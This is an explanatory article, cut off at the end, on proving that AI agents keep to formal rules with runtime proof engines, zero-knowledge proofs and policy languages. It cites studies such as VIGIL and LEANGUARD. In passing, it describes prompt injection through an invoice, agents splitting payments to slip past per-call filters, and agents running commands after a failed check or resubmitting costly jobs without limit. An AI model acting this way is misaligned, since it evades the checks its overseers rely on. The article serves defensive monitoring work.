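# Proving that AI systems keep to their rules: runtime proof engines, zero-knowledge proofs and their limits

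## What would it mean to prove that an AI system kept to a rule?

Proving that an AI system kept to a rule means showing, by steps that another party can check mechanically, that the system's behaviour met an exactly stated condition. The subject combines cryptography with formal verification, which applies mathematical logic to programs. It matters more now that language models act as well as write. Companies connect a model to tools (functions that send an email, move money or edit a file), and the model picks which tool to call and with what arguments. Such a system is called an agent. Testing an agent means running it on a sample of cases and counting the failures, which doesn't establish what it will do in other cases. A proof, where one is possible, covers every case that falls under its statement.

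The two main techniques are *runtime proof engines* and *zero-knowledge proofs*. A runtime proof engine is a program, separate from the AI system, that uses formal logic to decide whether a proposed action satisfies a formally stated rule, and blocks the action if it does not. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A bank could use an engine to stop a forbidden payment, and a zero-knowledge proof to convince an outsider, without disclosing its records, that its payments kept to the rule.

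### A payments assistant with three rules

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theoretical paper on guards for tool-using agents, uses a small example in which an assistant acts for a user through two tools. One sends an email, and the other transfers money to a recipient. The assistant has three rules.

- It may not email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- It may not pay any one recipient more than a fixed cap in a day.
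- Once the user revokes access, it must send nothing further.

Ray writes the cap as a letter. Suppose it is 500 and the assistant has already paid a landlord 430 today. A new transfer is allowed only if the total so far plus the proposed amount stays within the cap. A transfer of 60 is allowed because it brings the total to 490, but a transfer of 80 is not, because it would bring the total to 510. The same 80 would be fine tomorrow, or today to a plumber, so nobody can judge the transfer on its own. The check also needs a record of earlier payments and a clock that the assistant cannot set.

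The email rule is harder. Addition is exact, but whether a text contains personal data is a judgement, and as Ray points out, only a fallible judge (in practice, usually another model) can make it. A proof could establish that no email the judge flagged was then sent to an unapproved address, but not that the judge flagged the right emails.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who asks for proof that the assistant respects the cap might want any of three things:

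1. This action met the rule.
2. This model satisfies the rule on every input.
3. This output came from this model.

The claim about the action concerns one event, in which the total was 430, the transfer was 60, and the sum was under 500. Establishing it doesn't require looking inside the model.

The claim about the model is much broader. It would mean that the assistant never even proposes a transfer over the cap, whatever emails, instructions and balances it receives. That can be false even if every payment that goes out is within the cap. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) put a runtime proof engine between five language models and the tools of simulated retail, airline and telecom service desks. Without the engine, the agents executed at least 33 record-changing calls that the formal policy forbade. With it, they executed none, although the engine denied 1,613 proposals,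 counting repeats. So the claim about the action held for every call executed with the engine, even though the claim about the model was false for all five models. Sankar and colleagues state that their guarantee covers the execution boundary, not the model's reasoning.

Proving where an output came from does not prove that it keeps to the rule. Lagrange, a company that builds a proof system for neural networks, describes a proof of origin as proving that "the output Y came from running the model on input X" while the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, stay hidden. If the assistant proposes the transfer of 80, such a proof could show that the approved model proposed it, but the transfer would still break the cap. A transfer of 60 would meet the cap even if a cheaper substitute model chose it. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay,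 2026) makes a similar distinction for digital signatures, which certify that a sender knew a certain key but not that the action was correct.

The claim a party needs, and the data it may not see, depend on its role. The operator, the company that runs the assistant, needs the claim about the action before the money leaves. It already holds the payment records, so an ordinary check is enough and a zero-knowledge proof is unnecessary. If it rents the model from a provider, it cannot see the weights, and it has a commercial reason to want proof that the provider ran the model named in the contract. A customer wants to know that the assistant kept to the cap on their own account, and has no right to see other customers' records. An auditor wants the same claim for all accounts over a year, but might not be permitted to read the personal data in them. A regulator deciding whether to approve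 the assistant before release has no actions to inspect yet, so ideally it would get the claim about the model, but the provider regards the weights as a trade secret.

*Show Me You Comply Without Showing Me Anything*, a paper on using zero-knowledge proofs in running machine-learning systems, describes an "intractable conflict" between laws that require AI systems to be auditable and the need to protect confidential data and proprietary models.

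### Specifications, traces and two kinds of property

A machine cannot check the rule "no more than 500 a day" until its details are settled, such as which time zone defines the day and whether a pending payment counts. A *specification* settles them by stating the rule in a formal language with an exact meaning. It applies to a *trace*, the ordered record of the system's actions up to a given moment, such as "paid the landlord 400, emailed the landlord, paid the landlord 30". An *invariant* is a condition that must hold in every state the system reaches, such as "today's total for each recipient is at most 500".

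Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, separated two classes of property that need different proofs. Informally, a *safety property* requires that some bad thing never happens. Formally, take an infinite execution $\sigma$ that violates the property $P$. Then some finite opening stretch of it, $\sigma_i$, is already beyond repair, whatever continuation $\beta$ comes next:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\, \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

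Once a transfer takes the day's total to 510, the assistant has broken the cap of 500, and nothing it does later can undo that. A refund an hour later may satisfy everybody involved, but the assistant still paid out more than 500 that day. All three of the assistant's rules are safety properties, as long as there is a fixed way to decide what counts as personal data.

A *liveness property* requires that some good thing eventually happens. Here every finite stretch $\alpha$ still has some continuation that satisfies the property:

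$$\forall \alpha\, \exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

"The assistant eventually pays every approved invoice" is a liveness property. No finite trace can refute it, because an invoice that has gone unpaid for a year might still be paid tomorrow. Adding a thirty-day deadline makes it a safety property, because a finite trace can then show that an invoice was not paid in time. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Pay the rent eventually, and pay nobody else first" combines a safety property, that nobody else is paid before the rent, with a liveness property, that the rent is eventually paid.

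A proof of safety is no evidence that a system is still useful, since an assistant that does nothing satisfies all three of its rules. In a second experiment, on deliberate attacks, Sankar and colleagues gave their agents permission to read records but not to change them. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, largely because many of those tasks required changing a record.

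A short argument can prove that a safety property holds for traces of any length. The day's total starts at 0, which is within the cap. Suppose it is within the cap before some action. If the action is not a transfer, the total does not change. If it is a transfer, the engine allows it only if the new total is at most 500. Either way, the total is still within the cap afterwards, so it stays within the cap after any number of actions. Alpern and Schneider call this an invariance argument. It relies only on facts about the engine, not the model. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to agents that run arbitrary commands on a computer, providing a way to prove that a policy satisfies an invariant such as "no network access after reading a sensitive file".

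### What has to work for the proof to count

Suppose the payment records show 430 but the true figure is 450, because a telephone payment has not been recorded yet. The engine allows the transfer of 60. Every step of its logic is correct, but the landlord has now received 510.

The *trusted base* of a guarantee is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the spending cap, it includes the payment records, the clock and whatever stops transfers from bypassing the engine. Sistla and colleagues list a large trusted base: the operating system's kernel, the layer that traces what each command does, the temporary file system in which commands run, the network proxy, the component that works out what an action means, and the core, compiler and runtime of Lean. (Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, software in which a small trusted core checks every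 step of a formal proof.) The main benefit of their approach is that the trusted base excludes the language model, which they assume an attacker may control completely.

A narrower task can have a much smaller trusted base. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a system that checks proofs about machine-language programs and has under 2,700 lines of trusted code. That figure covers the logic, the definition of safety and the checker, so it is not directly comparable to a trusted base that includes an operating system.

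The specification belongs in the trusted base too. If somebody typed 5,000 where the customer meant 500, the engine will enforce 5,000. Gabbay makes the same point about cryptographic certificates, which can show that an action satisfies the formal specification but not that the specification was the right one.

### Why checking a proof is easier than finding one

A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is either an assumption or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. A checker goes down the list and tests each line. Someone searching for a proof has to choose each line. If ten rules apply at each of fifty steps, there are $10^{50}$ possible derivations, but the checker makes only fifty tests on the one it receives. Good search software avoids trying most of the possibilities, but the search still takes most of the effort. Necula (1997) writes in *Proof-Carrying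 Code* that proof checking "is believed to be much easier than proof generation".

For 430 plus 60, finding a proof is hardly more work than checking it, since the check is a sum. The difference matters for statements about all traces or all inputs. Nobody has to trust whoever found the proof, who may be careless or hostile, because a flawed proof fails the check. Proofs can also be checked in advance. Sankar and colleagues check their proofs about the engine once, when they build the policy, and the engine constructs no new proof for each call.

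### Two lines of descent

The idea of watching a program and stopping it before it breaks a rule is old in computer security. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) analysed mechanisms that follow a running system's steps and terminate it when the next step would violate the policy. Schneider called this execution monitoring. Such a monitor can use only the past steps and the proposed next step to make its decision. One of Schneider's example policies forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and refuses every send in the second. Replacing "file read" with "access revoked" gives the assistant's third rule.

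Proof-carrying code moves the checking to before the program runs. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996), an operating system's kernel publishes a safety policy, and each program from an untrusted source comes with a formal proof that its code obeys the policy. The kernel checks the proof and can then run the code without monitoring it. Necula reports that network filters written this way ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in the standard safe language, which the kernel had to interpret.

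A monitor therefore supports the claim about the action, one action at a time, while proof-carrying code supports the claim about every input for a small program. Nobody can prove the claim about every input for a large language model that handles payments. Sankar and colleagues combine the two ideas. They prove that their engine gives the right verdict on every possible history, then use it to monitor a model without proving anything about the model itself.

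The other line of work comes from cryptography. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) observed that a proof usually reveals more than the truth of the theorem, and defined zero-knowledge proofs as proofs that reveal only that the statement is true. For example, the obvious way to prove that a road network allows a round trip through every town exactly once is to show the route, but a zero-knowledge proof would keep the route secret. A prover makes the proof and a verifier checks it, accepting a very small probability of error.

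Their own examples concerned special questions in number theory. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson then showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that, assuming secure encryption exists, the method extends to every statement with a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "The hidden total plus 60 is at most 500" is one such statement. Gabbay combines the two lines of work by proposing what amounts to a cryptographic version of proof-carrying code, in which an agent attaches to each important action a short certificate that the action satisfies an agreed policy.

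### A description, not a product

"Runtime proof engine" is a descriptive term, and the people who build such programs mostly use other names. Ray uses "gate". Sistla and colleagues call theirs a policy engine, as does *Sapien* (2026), whose software turns a policy into an automaton and tests each tool call against it. Oracle's *From AI Assistance to Governed AI Action* uses "deterministic decision engine". Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Web Services use "automated reasoning" in *Prove It, Part 2* for translating business policies into formal logic that can control an agent's actions.

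A second language model that judges each proposed transfer does not qualify, however good its judgments are. As Sistla and colleagues note, such a monitor remains probabilistic, and it is open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. For example, the landlord's invoice could contain an instruction to approve the 80. That instruction would not affect an engine that adds 80 to 430.

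## How is a rule written so that a machine can check it?

An engine can check the rule "no more than 500 a day" by adding 80 to 430 only because somebody has already written the rule as a sum. Of the assistant's other two rules, one needs a formula about the order of events, and the other needs a formula that contains a judgement.

### The three rules as formulas

For the cap, Ray keeps one counter for each pair of a recipient $k$ and a day $w$. The engine allows a transfer of amount $v$ only if

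$$\text{spent}(k,w) + v \le 500$$

and then adds $v$ to the counter. A trusted clock attaches the day to each transfer. Nothing has to reset the counter at midnight, because a transfer on a new day belongs to a new pair, whose counter starts at zero.

The revocation rule involves no arithmetic, only order. Temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, expresses it as

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{revoke} \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{send})$$

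where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at this point in the trace and at every later one". An engine cannot see later points, so it uses an equivalent formula that looks back:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{send} \rightarrow \neg\mathbf{O}\,\text{revoke})$$

Here $\mathbf{O}$ means "at this point or at some earlier one". A monitor with two states, like Schneider's, is enough to check it.

For an email to recipient $r$ with body $b$, the personal-data rule is

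$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{email}(r,b) \wedge \text{PII}(b) \rightarrow r \in \text{Approved})$$

Everything in this formula is exact except $\text{PII}(b)$, "the body contains personal data". In practice, a classifier gives the text a score, and the engine treats $\text{PII}(b)$ as true if the score reaches a threshold. Amazon's guide *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* includes a rule that stops a bank's agent from filing a dispute if a classifier gives a confidence score of at least 0.2 that the description contains a US Social Security number. The 0.2 threshold is the default used when the written rule doesn't specify one.

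### What each language can express

The simplest languages in use are access-control languages, which decide one request at a time. In Cedar, which Amazon developed, a policy states who may do what to which resource, and under what conditions:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when { context.amount > 500 };
```

This policy refuses a single transfer of 600 but allows two transfers of 300, because Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests. Cedar could enforce the daily cap only if another trusted program supplied the running total as part of the request. This narrowness makes Cedar policies easy to analyse. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), a compiler translates them into formulas for an SMT solver (a program that decides whether logical formulas about numbers and other data can all be true together), and the translation is sound, complete and decidable.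 Software can therefore always determine, for example, whether the old and new versions of a policy permit exactly the same requests.

Datalog, a language of facts and if-then rules, is better at following chains. Two rules can track sensitive data through any number of copies: a file is tainted if it is sensitive, and a file is tainted if the agent copied a tainted file into it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) applies this to an agent that redacts one file, joins the result to a second, and might then send the output to an outside vendor. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses Datalog for rules that depend on which model call produced a message and which approvals led to an action. Evaluation always finishes, and the time it takes grows polynomially with the number of facts. But plain Datalog has no arithmetic, so the spending cap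 needs an extension.

Temporal logic suits rules about order and timing. Its original form describes infinite executions, but an engine has only a finite trace, so practical versions define what it means for a rule to hold at the current end of the trace. In mid-2026 AWS released Dogwood, which adds temporal conditions to Cedar. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), a condition can test whether an event happened within a time window, count events, count distinct values or add up amounts. An engine can then check the cap by adding up earlier transfers to the same recipient. Cedar's analysis tools do not work on temporal conditions, so AWS made Dogwood a separate language.

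Lean can express all of these rules, and theorems about them as well. A typical theorem has a precondition, which must hold before an action, and a postcondition, which must hold after it:

```
def pay (spent v : Nat) : Nat := spent + v

theorem cap_kept (spent v : Nat) (h : spent + v ≤ 500) :
    pay spent v ≤ 500 := h
```

The precondition is `h`, the engine's test. The postcondition, `pay spent v ≤ 500`, is that the new total is within the cap. The proof here is trivial, but no algorithm can find a proof of every true statement that Lean can express, so in general a person or a model has to supply the proof. Sistla and colleagues embed a small language in Lean so that policy authors don't have to work in full Lean. A policy in this language consists of lists of resources, if-then-else rules that allow or deny an action, and a default for actions that no rule matches.

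### Translating prose into logic

Most companies already have their rules in prose, and few compliance officers can write temporal formulas. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) points out that templates reliably translate a limited range of sentences into such formulas, while neural models handle ordinary prose but don't guarantee a correct translation.

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks (ARc) use language models to translate natural language into formal logic, which a solver then checks. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and An, Bayless and colleagues describe it in a fuller version of the paper. ARc checks what a chatbot tells people about a policy, not what an agent does, but both tasks require a formal version of a prose document.

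ARc builds that version in advance. It splits the document into passages, and a language model picks out the statements in each passage that have a logical form. The model declares variables for them and writes rules in SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. If a declaration is malformed, the model receives the error and tries again. ARc then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and collects the rules into one policy model, which experts can correct. The rules can contain arithmetic but no quantifiers such as "for every recipient". They also cannot refer to a trace, so a running total would have to be supplied as a variable.

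When the chatbot answers a question, three language models independently translate the question and answer into premises $P$ and a conclusion $C$. A solver then tests whether each translation implies $P \rightarrow C$ without making $P$ contradictory. ARc uses a solver rather than comparing the wording of the translations because two formulas can look different and mean the same thing. The confidence score is the share of translations that pass this test. By default all three must agree. If they don't, ARc reports an ambiguity and shows two readings with a case on which they differ.

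If the translations agree, the solver compares them with the policy model $M$. The answer is valid if $M$ and $P$ together imply $C$, and invalid if they imply the opposite. If they imply neither, ARc labels the answer "satisfiable", meaning it could be true or false depending on unstated facts. If $P$ contradicts $M$, the result is "impossible".

An and colleagues illustrate this with a park that charges 50 dollars. A low-season reduction, a senior discount, a processing fee and tax change the price, and visitors can buy credits below face value. A senior with 35.40 dollars asks about a low-season visit, and the chatbot wrongly replies that this is not enough. The visit costs 35.75 dollars without credits, but using 15 dollars' worth of credits, which cost 9 dollars, lowers the total to about 35.34, even though it also shrinks the discount. The solver found this case, while Claude Sonnet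 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two language models from 2025, both judged the reply correct.

### What the 99 percent measures

For their main test, An and colleagues used ConditionalQA, a set of questions whose answers hold only under certain conditions. They altered some of the answers mechanically by removing conditions, negating claims or merging contradictory ones. This gave 377 correct examples and 186 that ARc should not approve. They ran each example three times, for 1,689 decisions in total, using policy models that no human had corrected.

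| | ARc approved | ARc did not approve |
|---|---|---|
| Answer was correct | 169 | 962 |
| Answer was not correct | 10 | 548 |

An and colleagues report a "soundness" of 99.4% as their main result. In logic, a sound system never accepts a false statement, but they define soundness as one minus the fraction of *all* decisions that were wrong approvals, or $1 - 10/1689$. A system that approved nothing would score 100%, and they acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention.

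Of the 179 answers ARc approved, 169 were correct, a precision of 94.4%, so about one approval in eighteen was wrong. ARc approved only 14.9% of all the correct answers.

Requiring three translations to agree cut ARc's wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but with a single translation it approved more of the correct answers (28.0%). Three language models judging the answers directly, with no solver, made 30 wrong approvals and approved 32.4% of the correct answers. Their precision was 92.4%, two points below ARc's, so ARc's advantage on this test came largely from approving fewer answers. An and colleagues defend this trade-off because a company can revise an unapproved answer or pass it to a person, whereas a wrongly approved answer reaches the customer. When they gave ARc's feedback to a chatbot answering questions about six businesses' real policies, the share of valid answers rose from 9% to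 46% in three rounds.

Amazon sells ARc as part of Bedrock Guardrails. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that responses adhere to business rules. Buliani and colleagues write that over 99% of the answers the system flagged as valid were valid. That would be the precision, which An and colleagues put at 94.4%. AWS's more careful technical documentation, *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, warns that the translation step may contain errors and that a "valid" result covers only the claims the system managed to translate. In its example, a student claims the right to hand in homework late on the strength of a forged medical note, and the claim might pass if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. The product returns its findings without blocking anything, and the customer's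 software determines what happens next.

A second product, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, does block agents' actions. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), teams can write rules in ordinary language and the service converts them to Cedar. It now converts them to Dogwood too. The service splits a document into single rules, sets aside those it cannot express, translates the rest, and uses a compiler to check that each result has correct syntax and that every name refers to a real tool or argument.

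### A calendar day or the last 24 hours

Suppose the assistant pays the landlord 300 at 23:00 on Monday and tries to pay another 300 at 01:00 on Tuesday. If "a day" means a calendar day, as in Ray's formula, the payments go into separate counters and the engine allows both. If it means any 24-hour period, the total is 600 and the engine blocks the second payment.

"No more than 500 a day" could limit payments per calendar day or over any rolling 24 hours. Someone who budgets by the day probably wants the calendar rule, but someone worried about a hijacked assistant probably wants the rolling one, since the calendar rule allows payments of 500 just before midnight and another 500 just after. The rolling rule is normally stricter because a calendar day is usually a 24-hour window. But when the clocks go back in autumn, the day lasts 25 hours. Payments of 300 at 00:10 and 23:50 are then 24 hours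 and 40 minutes apart, so the rolling rule allows both, while the calendar rule doesn't because they total 600 on the same day.

An and colleagues list "implicit temporal scoping" as one cause of wrong translations. The target language can also affect how a rule's time limit is interpreted. Dogwood's time windows look back from the current call, and calendar-based windows are still on its roadmap, according to InfoQ. AWS tells people writing rules to state explicitly if a limit should reset on a calendar boundary, because that needs a different control.

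"Pay" is ambiguous as well. A Dogwood rule can add up either the transfers that the agent requested or those that went through. InfoQ repeats Amazon's example of three simultaneous transfers of 2,000 dollars under a 5,000-dollar cap. A rule that counts completed transfers allows all three, because none has gone through yet, while a rule that counts requests refuses the third. But if requests are counted, refused ones also count toward the cap. With 430 already paid, a refused request for 80 brings the total to 510, and the engine will then refuse a transfer of 60 that the original rule allows.

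A rule's effect also depends on whose history it covers. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that Dogwood conditions in AgentCore cover only the current session, and that a new session starts a new count. An assistant that has paid the landlord 430 could open another session and have the full 500 available again.

### Finding a wrong rule

The most direct remedy is for a person to read the compiled rule. ARc displays its rules in structured English, which it produces from templates so that no language model can introduce a new error. An and colleagues tried human correction on Ryanair's refund policy. On 62 test decisions, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. The work took several person-hours, and the reviewers had used about two-thirds of the tests while making their corrections, so the improvement on new questions may be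 smaller. The reviewers also found ambiguities in the policy itself. For example, it offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether a passenger who travelled anyway qualifies.

A solver can search for contradictions between rules automatically. In the Ryanair policy, one extracted rule denied a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and another granted a refund to anyone denied boarding. The two rules conflict for a passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated. The extraction had dropped the first rule's exceptions, which appeared later in the document. Buliani and colleagues describe automatic checks that flag an agent's Cedar policy if it would allow every request of some kind, deny everything, or have no effect.

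It is harder to determine whether a rule can ever fire when the rule depends on history. Ray proves that no program can determine this for every rule in a language with two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. Such counters can simulate any computer program, so determining whether a rule can fire would require determining whether an arbitrary program halts. Caps and revocations are easier because their counters only go up and the rule compares them only with fixed numbers. For a cap of 500, all totals above 500 are equivalent, which leaves 502 cases, one for each total from 0 to 500 and one for everything higher. Recipients do not affect one another's totals, so the analysis needs to follow only one recipient. An automatic check is therefore possible in principle for the calendar-day cap, although Amazon's current tools don't offer one for temporal conditions.

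These searches find logical defects, and neither version of the spending cap has any, since both are consistent and both can be triggered. Several systems that *FOL-Proof* (2026) surveys translate the formula back into prose and compare it with the original. That may not help either, since both versions could come back as "no more than 500 a day". ARc's three translations would not help, because they cover the chatbot's answers and not the policy document. Even if ARc translated the policy three times, the translations might all rest on the same assumption about what a day is.

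A test case can separate the two versions only if it contains payments on which they differ, such as a pair on either side of midnight. ARc can use a solver to generate cases from the policy model, and a person then judges whether each verdict is right. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) goes further for software, pairing a formal statement of what a program should do with a test suite and proofs about how well the two agree. A user still has to review the result, and the paper avoids the term "end-to-end formal verification" because nobody has proved all the translations correct. If someone writes down both versions of the cap, a solver can easily produce two payments on which they differ, but someone must first notice that "a day" has two meanings.

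## How does a proof engine check an action before it takes effect?

Suppose the customer chooses the calendar day. So far on Tuesday, the assistant has paid the landlord 400, sent the landlord an email, and paid another 30. It now proposes a further transfer, and the engine must decide whether to allow it before the bank receives anything.

### One transfer, from proposal to verdict

The engine first intercepts the call. The assistant has no direct connection to the bank, so its proposed transfer waits at the engine. The engine then turns the record and the proposed call into typed facts, which are entries with named fields in a fixed format. This allows the same rule to apply whether a tool sends a payment as a shell command or as a structured request.

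| Event | Action | Recipient | Amount | Day | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | transfer | landlord | 400 | Tuesday | done |
| 2 | email | landlord | | Tuesday | done |
| 3 | transfer | landlord | 30 | Tuesday | done |
| 4 | transfer | landlord | 60 | Tuesday | proposed |

Next the engine instantiates the rule, which means replacing its general terms with the values of this case. "For every recipient and day, the total is at most 500" becomes a statement about the landlord and Tuesday. Writing $a_1$, $a_3$ and $a_4$ for the three amounts, the engine sends an SMT solver this formula:

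$$a_1 = 400 \;\wedge\; a_3 = 30 \;\wedge\; a_4 = 60 \;\wedge\; a_1 + a_3 + a_4 \le 500$$

A formula is *satisfiable* if some choice of values for its variables makes it true, and *unsatisfiable* if no choice does. Here the facts leave only one choice, and it gives a total of 490. The formula is satisfiable, so the engine forwards the transfer. For a transfer of 80 the formula is

$$a_1 = 400 \;\wedge\; a_3 = 30 \;\wedge\; a_4 = 80 \;\wedge\; a_1 + a_3 + a_4 \le 500$$

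The first three parts imply that the total is 510, and the last part contradicts this. The solver therefore returns "unsatisfiable", so the engine blocks the transfer.

If the engine allows a transfer, it has to record that transfer before checking another. Otherwise, simultaneous transfers could together exceed the cap, as in Amazon's example.

"Satisfiable" means only that the rule holds for at least one choice of the unknown values. Suppose the engine has a record that event 3 was a transfer but has lost the amount. The solver can then assign any value to $a_3$. With $a_3 = 0$ the total is 480, so the formula for the transfer of 80 is satisfiable and the engine allows a forbidden payment. It is safer for the engine to replace the rule with its opposite, $a_1 + a_3 + a_4 > 500$, and allow the transfer only if that formula is unsatisfiable. With $a_3$ unknown, the solver finds a violating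 value such as 21, and the engine blocks the transfer. When every value is known, the two queries always lead to the same decision.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, use the first form of the query for an agent that makes transfers under a daily limit of 500. Their engine reads the amount from the call itself and ignores any proof that the model supplies, since a model could otherwise justify a transfer of 60 and send 80. They also protect the limit. If $\ell$ is the limit and $p$ is the agent's privilege level, every state must satisfy

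$$\ell \ne 500 \;\rightarrow\; p \ge 10$$

The agent has level 1, so a request to raise its own limit is unsatisfiable too.

In Wu and colleagues' transfer scenario, the engine gave the right verdict in every run with five language models, while a sixth model produced no valid runs. A filter that checked each transfer separately was right only half the time with four of the five, because it let through large payments that the agent had split into small ones. The engine's perfect score is to be expected, since every attack broke a rule that the engine already had in exact form. Wu and colleagues tested only this scenario and one simulated data theft, and they describe the tests as illustrations, not a benchmark.

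### Finding the step that broke the rule

A bare refusal isn't much help to an agent that has to replan or to a person reading the log. Solvers can also return an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the formulas that is contradictory on its own. For the transfer of 80, the core contains the three amounts and the cap, but not the email. The core is minimal, because dropping any one of its four formulas makes the other three satisfiable.

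This explains the refusal, but it lists three payments when only the last one broke the cap. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise answer by holding the facts fixed and attaching a separate condition to each event. For the cap, the condition on a transfer would be that the total up to and including it is at most 500. The conditions on events 1 and 3 hold, with totals of 400 and 430. The condition on event 4 fails because the total is 510. The core therefore contains only that condition, which is labelled with its event number.

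VIGIL enforces the written rules in *skills*, which are reusable packages of instructions, scripts and tools that companies publish for agents. A skill's documentation might require the agent to ask before deleting anything, but usually no software makes the agent comply. VIGIL's policy language was designed for rules about the order of events and about what happened to a particular object. It can compare values but can't add them, so it would need an extension to enforce the spending cap.

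### A violation that no single call reveals

Li and colleagues' main example is an agent that processes video from a car's dashboard camera and marks the moving objects. Because the camera moves with the car, the agent first estimates the camera's motion and saves the result as a file, $M$. It then uses $M$ to align the frames, so anything that still moves must be a separate object. One rule requires the agent to validate any such intermediate file before using it.

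In the recorded run, the agent produces $M$, uses it without validating it, creates the final mask of moving objects, and then validates that mask. Every call is permitted and has arguments in the right format, and the run includes a validation. But an error in $M$ could mark a pedestrian as background, and the format check on the mask would not detect this.

A filter that sees only the call that uses $M$ can't tell whether an earlier call validated it. Remembering that *some* validation took place would not be enough either, because the rule concerns this particular file. VIGIL expresses this by using the same variable in both halves of the rule: if a step uses $x$, an earlier step must have validated $x$. For the step that uses $M$, event 5, the instantiated condition is

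$$\text{use}(e_5, M) \;\rightarrow\; \bigvee_{e' < e_5} \text{validate}(e', M)$$

The large symbol means "or", taken over all earlier events. The facts make the left side true and every alternative on the right is false, so the formula is unsatisfiable, and the core identifies event 5. A payments assistant would need the same kind of rule so that an approval for one invoice does not cover another.

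When VIGIL finds a violation in a pending call, the surrounding software blocks the call. It can then stop the run, ask the user, or restore an earlier checkpoint and let the agent try another way. Some rules require a step after a call rather than before it, and VIGIL checks those only when the run ends.

VIGIL reaches its verdict on $M$ by inferring that no validation happened, since the record contains none. That inference is valid only if the record is complete, which Li and colleagues assume. The effect of a gap depends on the rule. If the record omits a validation, VIGIL blocks a legitimate step. If it omits a revocation of access, an engine enforcing the assistant's third rule would let a forbidden email through.

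### How well VIGIL does

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded agent runs labelled by hand, 72 with violations and 80 without. They compared it with three alternatives. AgentSpec evaluates each rule when the agent proposes the action that triggers it. Progent turns a policy into a list of permitted calls. The third was a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which read the whole run and gave a verdict.

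| System | Violations caught, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 | 92.6% |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 | 76.8% |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 | 57.6% |
| Progent | 40 | 47 | 50.3% |

VIGIL caught 95.8% of violations (its recall), and 89.6% of its alarms were right (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 15.8 points above the language model's. The whole advantage came from recall, since the language model's precision was slightly higher, at 90.6%.

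VIGIL's advantage also depends on the kind of violation. Li and colleagues ran the systems on two public benchmarks, AgentDojo (629 cases of prompt injection) and SafeAgentBench (546 cases of task planning for agents that act in a physical setting). Most violations in these benchmarks are visible in a single call, and VIGIL led the language model by only 0.1 points on AgentDojo and led AgentSpec by 0.3 points on SafeAgentBench.

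Two features of the main test probably make VIGIL look better than it is. First, Li and colleagues kept a violating run only if they could identify the broken rule and the responsible steps from the record, and they discarded unclear cases, so the recall figure leaves out violations that the record doesn't show. Second, almost half of the test runs contained a violation, far more than most companies would expect in normal use. VIGIL raised a false alarm on 10% of the harmless runs. If one run in a hundred contained a violation, the same error rates would produce about 990 false alarms and 96 correct ones in 10,000 runs, so only about one alarm in eleven would be right.

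A second study used 216 runs of real skill packages from NVIDIA, Databricks, Trail of Bits and others. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and Li and colleagues confirmed 34 as violations. In one case, a Databricks skill required the agent to stop immediately if a command-line tool was older than a certain version. The version check did not return the result needed to continue, and the agent ran the tool's commands anyway. Other skills in the same package included instructions to run those commands but left out the version rule.

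In at least one confirmed violation, the agent broke no written rule. A package from NVIDIA set no limit on retries, and the agent kept resubmitting jobs to expensive processors after failures. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. The fault was in the documentation, and VIGIL could find it only because somebody had supplied the missing rule. The study also replaced the external tools with stand-ins that only logged each call, so it shows which calls VIGIL would have blocked, not how agents or real systems respond to a block. The count of confirmed alerts also doesn't show how many violations VIGIL missed.

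### Why an exact check still makes mistakes

The solver's answer follows from the formulas it receives, so VIGIL's mistakes come from the facts or from the rule.

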